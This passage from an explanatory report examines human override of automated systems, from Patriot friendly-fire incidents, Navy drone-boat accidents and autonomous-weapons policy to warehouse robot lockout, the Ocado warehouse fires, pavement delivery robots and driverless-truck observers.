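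This improvised override combined two decisions, lifting the block and firing the weapon, in one command. Factory engineers avoid the same mistake by requiring a second, deliberate command to restart a machine after its emergency stop is reset.

### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

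The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also found that the main electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot shared too little information with other air defences. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed the system had performed as designed. Raytheon had an interest in saying so, but its claim is compatible with the board's criticism because the board was partly criticising the design.

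Army investigators were harsher about training. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes their complaint that crews practised "rote drills" instead of judgement, in a culture of "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had described the same loss of skill in plant operators, and the crews' trust in the software fits the definition of automation bias.

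Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Across all 41,000 sorties, the rate is about one in 20,000. The rate per engagement matters more to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm, and the rate per sortie matters more to a pilot deciding whether to fly. Patriot also probably intercepted all nine ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

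After the second shootdown, the Air Force tightened human control by barring Patriot batteries from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept, so nobody learned how much harm the rule would have allowed.

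An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the crews responsible, according to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications and added checks on firing decisions. In 2017 Hawley still thought the crews' training was too short, and argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Hawley had a stake in being proved right, but the official inquiries support much of his criticism.

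### The drone boats off California

The US Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats off California in the summer of 2025. In June, support vessels were towing boats built by BlackSea Technologies out of a harbour for a test. One of the uncrewed boats suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention.

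The towed boats were supposed to be passive. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), which quotes Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, says their engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. Nobody was meant to switch on the autonomy mode until the boats were well out to sea.

In July, a BlackSea boat and one from its rival Saronic collided in another test. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a video of one boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed from its right.

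A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error. The problems included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. Splitting control this way makes an override less reliable, because a stop order has to reach whichever program is controlling the engine.

The crew of the towing vessel had less protection than a factory worker normally has. Leaving an engine in neutral when software can put it back into gear is similar to a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on and is unsuitable when people are in danger. A physical switch that isolated the engine during the tow would have protected the crew no matter which program failed.

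### Why few military failures become public

The public knows about the boat accidents largely through unnamed sources and a leaked video. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, and the military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18. An attack drone that hits the wrong target usually destroys itself too, and neither army in Ukraine has much reason to disclose the mistake.

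The evidence on military drones and uncrewed boats is weaker than the evidence on robotaxis. California can make Waymo report its stalled cars, while much of the information about weapons comes from armies, manufacturers and analysts who favour or oppose them. The Patriot inquiries explain two failures in detail, but they can't show how often a modern drone with terminal autonomy strikes something its pilot did not choose.

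### Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override.

The directive's best-known requirement is that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the Pentagon's policy. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing where and when to launch a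 weapon that then finds its own targets.

The Pentagon must also test these weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and test them again after changes. Operators need clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match its operator's intentions, or else end the attack or get further instructions. A drone with a jammed link can't get instructions, so it would have to end any attack it couldn't finish within those limits. It may strike without contact if it stays within them.

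Testing against an enemy that adapts is harder than testing a parachute, because even thousands of error-free trials would stop being good evidence once the enemy changed its decoys or camouflage.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The exceptions are large:

- Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected need no such approval, which would seem to cover the usual form of terminal autonomy.
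- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode would seem to qualify, despite its record in 2003.
- The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't check how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. The Pentagon repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since addressed part of this problem with a provision on the notification of waivers, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

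On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also worried that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing an incident that would lead an allied country to restrict US access to its bases.

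Analysts disagree about what to change. CSIS wants the definition to cover both weapons and the software that assigns targets to many of them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people often confuse. The CSIS proposal would close a gap, because an operator who approves a target that software has picked may add as little judgement as the Patriot crews did.

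Suppliers can also set limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

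### The Red Cross's call for binding limits

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude one by 2026. As of March 2026, countries still had not agreed on a definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

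| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | US department policy | Treaty binding the states that join |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Allowed after senior review | Banned |
| Unpredictable weapons | Testing must reduce failures to an acceptable level | Banned |
| Other autonomous weapons | Time and area must match the operator's intentions | Limits on targets, time, area, scale and situations of use |
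| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation |

Militaries reply that people are too slow to respond to some attacks and can't supervise a weapon they can't reach. The argument about speed is strong for missile defence, where waiting for permission may mean being hit, but it is a weak objection to the Red Cross's proposal, which would still allow tightly limited weapons that target incoming missiles. Speed is also a poor excuse for the attack on the Tornado, because the people who fired had a minute and should have used more of it.

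Jamming is a more serious objection, because no treaty can keep a radio link open. If every autonomous weapon had to be able to receive a late order to stop, an enemy could disable it by jamming the link. CSIS adds that Russia is learning from each engagement while the United States deliberates. However, people can set limits before launch on what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone with 30 seconds of permitted autonomy can travel about 800 metres, while one with ten minutes can travel about 17 kilometres and encounter many things its operator never saw. The directive already accepts such limits in principle, but lets commanders decide how tight they should be.

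The sharpest disagreement is over weapons that select people as targets. A tank stays recognisable until someone destroys it, but a soldier can surrender or be wounded, and the laws of war then forbid an attack. A drone that has lost its link to its operator would have to recognise that change by itself.

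## Warehouse robots, pavement delivery robots and driverless trucks

Overriding a machine by cutting its power works best in a warehouse, where the robots move slowly on a flat floor, no traffic comes up behind them, and the company decides who may go near them. Pavement robots keep some of these advantages, but a driverless truck on a motorway has almost none.

### Fences, scanners, stop buttons and padlocks

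Warehouses use fences to separate workers from robots, and a switch on each gate stops the machines inside when somebody opens it. Where people and robots share a floor, laser scanners replace the fence. A robot typically slows when its scanner detects something in an outer zone and stops when it detects something in an inner one.

The inner zone must be large enough for the machine to stop before a person reaches it. For a fixed machine, engineers usually multiply a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second by the time from detection to standstill, then add an allowance for an outstretched arm. If that time is 0.6 seconds and the allowance is 0.85 metres, the zone must extend about 1.8 metres. A mobile robot needs a larger zone because it also moves towards the person.

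Emergency stops are for dangers that the fences and scanners miss. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for them, an emergency stop must take priority over the machine's other functions and stay engaged until someone releases it by hand. Releasing it must not restart the machine. But somebody has to notice the danger and press the button, and a worker with a trapped arm may be unable to reach it. The standard therefore allows the button only as an addition to other safeguards.

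Pressing the button doesn't make it safe to climb inside, since a colleague could release it and restart the machine. For that, workers use lockout, which isolates a machine from its energy supply and physically prevents anyone from reconnecting it. Suppose a box has jammed a robotic arm that lifts parcels off a conveyor. Under US rules, the technician who clears it would do roughly this:

1. Warn the people nearby and stop the arm with its ordinary controls.
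2. Turn off the switch that disconnects the power and fasten it with a personal padlock.
3. Release any stored energy, for instance by lowering the arm and venting the compressed air that works its gripper.
4. Try to start the arm, to check that the right switch is off.
5. Go in, clear the jam and bring out all the tools.
6. Check that nobody is inside, remove the padlock and restart the arm from outside the fence.

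While the lockout padlock is on, no software error or misunderstanding in a control room can restore power. But if the full procedure takes ten minutes and the jam takes 20 seconds to clear, a worker on a busy shift has a strong reason to skip it. Mobile robots carry their own batteries, so switching off the power at the wall doesn't disable them.

### Deaths and injuries in US workplace records

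Skipping lockout has killed people since the early days of industrial robots. In 1984 a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience entered a robot's working area without shutting off the power, and the robot pinned the operator against a fixed pole. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, note that many people considered the operator among the most adept at working with the plant's two robots.

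*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths involving robots in the federal census of workplace deaths. In 32 of them (78%), the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. The records mention maintenance of the robot in 24 cases (59%). Seventeen of those records give details, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Workers are most tempted to skip a full lockout for short, unplanned jobs like these.

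Maintenance probably takes up much less than 59% of the time people spend near robots. If it took up a tenth, an hour of maintenance would be about 13 times as deadly as an hour of other work.

The share of deaths whose descriptions mention maintenance rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017. But the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, so better records may explain at least part of the rise.

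*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined severe injuries reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator. Fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations and head and torso fractures, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, by Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), examined a much larger set of mostly minor injuries.

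| Records | Period | Total | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| US severe-injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Ohio injury claims (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

A stop control is of little use if people can't reach it safely. One of the Ohio claims came from a worker who reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch. The vehicle moved and a wheel ran over the worker's hand.

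Workers can still get hurt when a robot's power is off, for example by straining their backs while lifting robot parts or falling while climbing on a machine. The power was off in 28% of the Ohio claims where the robot's state was clear.

Ohio's yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades. Suresh and colleagues partly attribute the fall to new safety standards, which is plausible, but the study didn't count robots or the hours people worked near them, so it can't show how much safer an hour of work near a robot became. Only four of the claims came from the transport, warehousing and utilities sector, so the evidence is much better for car factories than for warehouses that use mobile robots.

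### Two fires at Ocado's warehouses

Some warehouse emergencies don't depend on movement, so stopping the robots won't end them. Ocado, a British online grocer, stores goods in a dense block of crates called a grid, with robots travelling on top. In February 2019 a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) gives the sequence of events:

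| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | Electrical arcing starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the automatic detectors have missed |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers start |
| Soon afterwards | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes |
| About an hour after ignition | Staff turn the sprinklers back on and call the fire service |

An electrical fault set fire to the plastic lid of a robot at Ocado's Andover warehouse, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Cutting the robot's power could not put out the plastic once it was burning. Stopping the other robots might have kept them from spreading burning material or getting in people's way, but the fire was deep inside a grid that Ocado had not designed for people to enter. Crews from seven fire services fought the fire for four days and could not save the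 building.

The most consequential override that night was shutting off the sprinklers. Staff presumably thought the fire was out, since they restored the water when they found that it wasn't. The fire grew significantly in the five minutes the sprinklers were off. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's follow-up report, *PRESENTATION* (2019), lists the sprinkler shutdown and the late call as contributory factors. A simple safeguard would be to let only the fire service decide when to turn off the water. False alarms would then cause more water damage, but that is minor compared with losing a warehouse.

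On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started another fire. About 800 staff left the building and around 100 firefighters attended, according to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021). They took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. But Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) reports that the damage covered less than 1% of the grid and that the site was operating again two days later.

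Ocado credits the evacuation, the sprinklers, the fire brigade and fire-containment measures, many of which it added after a safety review in 2019. It doesn't credit stopping the robots, which had already collided before anyone could have pressed a button. The two fires had different causes, so comparing them can't show how much each measure helped, but the contrast suggests that automatic protection worked better when people left it running.

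### Robots on the pavement

Pavement delivery robots work among the public, where a company can't fence people out or train them. The robots are safer than cars mainly because they are small and slow. A Starship Technologies robot weighs about 35 kilograms and travels at up to 6 kilometres per hour. At that speed it has about as much kinetic energy as a 5-kilogram bag that has fallen one metre. Anyone can stop it by standing in front of it, and two people can usually lift it out of the way.

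The number of robots one person can oversee depends on how much of the driving the software does. Coco's early robots had a remote driver for the whole trip, so each driver could handle only one. In 2019, Kiwibot's staff in Colombia guided robots around Berkeley, California, by sending each one a new waypoint every five to ten seconds, and one person could manage about three. Starship has said that its robots drive themselves 99% of the time. If they need a person for the other 1%, the fan-out formula gives a maximum of 100 robots per person.

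People are most likely to take over at road crossings, on blocked pavements and when a robot is stuck, but they can also misjudge the situation. In September 2022 a Serve Robotics robot drove through a police cordon outside Hollywood High School after a bystander lifted the tape. Serve said its policy was for human supervisors to help robots at intersections and in difficult situations. As with the school bus in Austin, human involvement did not keep the machine out of a place it should not have entered.

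A stopped pavement robot is usually harmless except to people who can't step round it. In Pittsburgh in 2019, a Starship robot stopped on a dropped kerb while a wheelchair user was trying to get off the road. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed a Serve robot getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter and stopping in front of him. People who use wheelchairs or scooters may also be unable to lift a robot, which is the physical override that works for most pedestrians. US state laws often require a robot to display its owner's contact details, but a phone call is too slow for someone stranded in traffic.

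A delivery robot's low speed is no advantage at a railway crossing. In January 2026, a Brightline passenger train in Miami hit a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks. Nobody was hurt, and Coco blamed a hardware failure. A remote driver can't move a robot whose hardware has failed, and a bystander should not step onto the tracks to lift it when a train is coming. The remote driver could call the railway's emergency number, which is on a sign at the crossing, but a train may need a kilometre or more to stop. A geofence that keeps robots off railway tracks would be more reliable, but it would mean longer routes or no service on the far side.

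### Why stopping is harder for a truck

A driverless truck that stops in its lane on a motorway is more dangerous than a robotaxi that does so on a quiet street, where it is mainly a nuisance, because motorway traffic needs much more room to stop. If the driver takes two seconds to react, a car at 25 miles per hour needs about 35 metres to stop with firm braking, while a heavy lorry at 65 miles per hour, braking at 4 metres per second squared, needs about 165 metres. A vehicle that hits the truck at 65 miles per hour without braking has nearly seven times the energy it would have at 25 miles per hour.

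The longer a stopped truck waits in a lane for help, the more likely it is to be hit. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 will approach the truck in ten minutes. If one driver in 10,000 fails to notice it in time, the chance of a collision is about 2%. The shoulder is safer, but on a US interstate it is typically about 3 metres wide and a trailer is 2.6 metres wide, which leaves less than half a metre between the truck and moving traffic.

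The software therefore has to get the truck off the road before anyone remote can help. Truck developer Waabi explains in *From closed course to public roads* that a human operator on board would normally notice a fault, take over and stop somewhere safe. Without one, the truck has to monitor its own components and make that decision.

Aurora's remote staff can send guidance to its trucks but can't drive them. If a truck has a problem, the software should pull it over somewhere safe and continue when it can. If a tyre bursts, Aurora has to send someone. If Aurora stationed crews every 200 miles along a route, a truck midway between two crews would be 100 miles from help, or about an hour and a half at 65 miles per hour.

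### Aurora's observers

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but less than three weeks later it put a person, whom it called an observer, back in the driver's seat. Aurora's chief executive explained in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that PACCAR, which built the trucks, had requested this because of "certain prototype parts". The observer had already been riding in the back on some trips. Urmson said that the observer would not operate the truck and that Aurora's testing showed the change was not necessary for safety.

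Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person in the driver's seat would be able to intervene if needed. But an Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers don't intervene while the truck is driving itself, and only help to get it going again if it pulls over. It might pull over for rain, for example, which Aurora had not yet approved its software to handle.

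These accounts may differ only in whether they describe the person's ability to intervene or their duty to do so. Someone behind a working steering wheel could presumably grab it, even if that wasn't part of the job. But an observer with no duty to watch the road would be a much poorer backup than a safety driver.

The job title also affects working hours. US rules generally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before a ten-hour break, but a 1,000-mile trip at 65 miles per hour takes more than 15 hours. In Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026), Aurora says the limit doesn't apply to observers because the software does all the driving. That is consistent if observers never take over, but if anyone relied on them to, they could be on watch after a driver would legally have had to stop.

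Aurora has since removed the observers from its newer trucks, made by International. TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that a roadside assistance specialist may still ride in the back on longer routes to fix problems, but not to supervise the driving. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), Aurora's rival Kodiak said in September that it had completed 93% of its safety case, the argument that its trucks can safely make long-haul trips without a driver. Kodiak said it would start those trips by the end of the year.

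By January 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a collision that the company attributed to its software. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a rate as high as one such collision every 83,000 miles. Large trucks in the United States have a fatal crash roughly once every 60 million miles. To show that its trucks do better, Aurora would need about 180 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would take four and a half years to cover that distance.

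### Bills that would require a person on board

In 2023, California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing law already gave regulators enough power. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, the following year.

In August 2026, Teamsters California (2026), the state branch of the truck drivers' union, sued the DMV over the rules that opened California's roads to heavy driverless vehicles. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the union argues the agency avoided a required study of the economic effects and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits days after the suit was filed. For now, both must keep a safety driver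 behind the wheel.

Supporters of an operator requirement want to protect drivers' jobs as well as road users. On safety, they can point out that a loaded truck may weigh 36 tonnes, and that a person on board can act when the data link fails. US rules also require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles within ten minutes, some up to 200 feet (61 metres) away. Software can't place triangles, but federal regulators agreed in October 2025 to let Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead.

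Opponents reply that paying someone to sit in every truck would remove much of the reason to automate it. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the Teamsters' new course obstructionist and contrasts it with the union's history of adapting to new technology. The vigilance experiments also give opponents a good safety argument, since an operator might have to watch a nearly faultless system for an 11-hour shift.

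That objection is strong against relying on operators to catch sudden errors once the software is good. It is weaker during testing, when errors are more frequent and Waymo's simulations suggest that safety drivers prevented collisions. It also doesn't apply to changing a tyre, placing triangles or talking to the police, which don't require constant attention. A law could require a safety driver until a company has good evidence that its software is safe, and later require help to reach a stopped truck within a set time. The company could decide whether to carry that help on board or station it along the route.

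California has already taken the first of these steps. A company must complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can test heavy trucks without one, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026). That much testing can expose bad software, but neither it nor Aurora's 250,000 miles is enough to prove that a truck is as safe as a good driver.

Guthrie (2026) reports in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* that the American Trucking Associations support a federal bill to keep vehicle safety regulations uniform across the country. Uniform rules would matter to driverless trucks because, if one state required an operator on board, a company could have to stop at the border to pick one up.

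### Europe's requirement for a supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as self-driving machines in warehouses, to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. This is a remote device that sends a supervisor information and alerts and accepts a few orders, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date confirmed in a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

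The supervisor may use the device only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The device must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see where the machine moves and works, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. This rule makes sense for starting a machine, because someone could be standing next to it. Read literally, however, it would also block a remote stop when a camera fails, which can't be the intention.

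The machine's basic safety can't depend on the supervisor. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must carry out its safety functions by itself while following a supervisor's order. A supervisor who restarts a robot by mistake should therefore not be able to make it hit someone its sensors have detected. But the restart could still hurt a worker who is reaching inside the robot, so the supervisor's on-screen controls don't replace locking the robot off with a padlock.

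Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the machine must not be able to operate if its supervisory function isn't active. In a fenced warehouse, this makes a lost connection inconvenient but safe. It would be dangerous for a truck on a motorway, but the regulation excludes road vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law. Pavement robots are probably too slow to count as motor vehicles under that law, so the Machinery Regulation may well apply to them. A robot that lost its connection halfway across a railway would then have to stop on the tracks, unless regulators accept that getting clear first is part of stopping safely.
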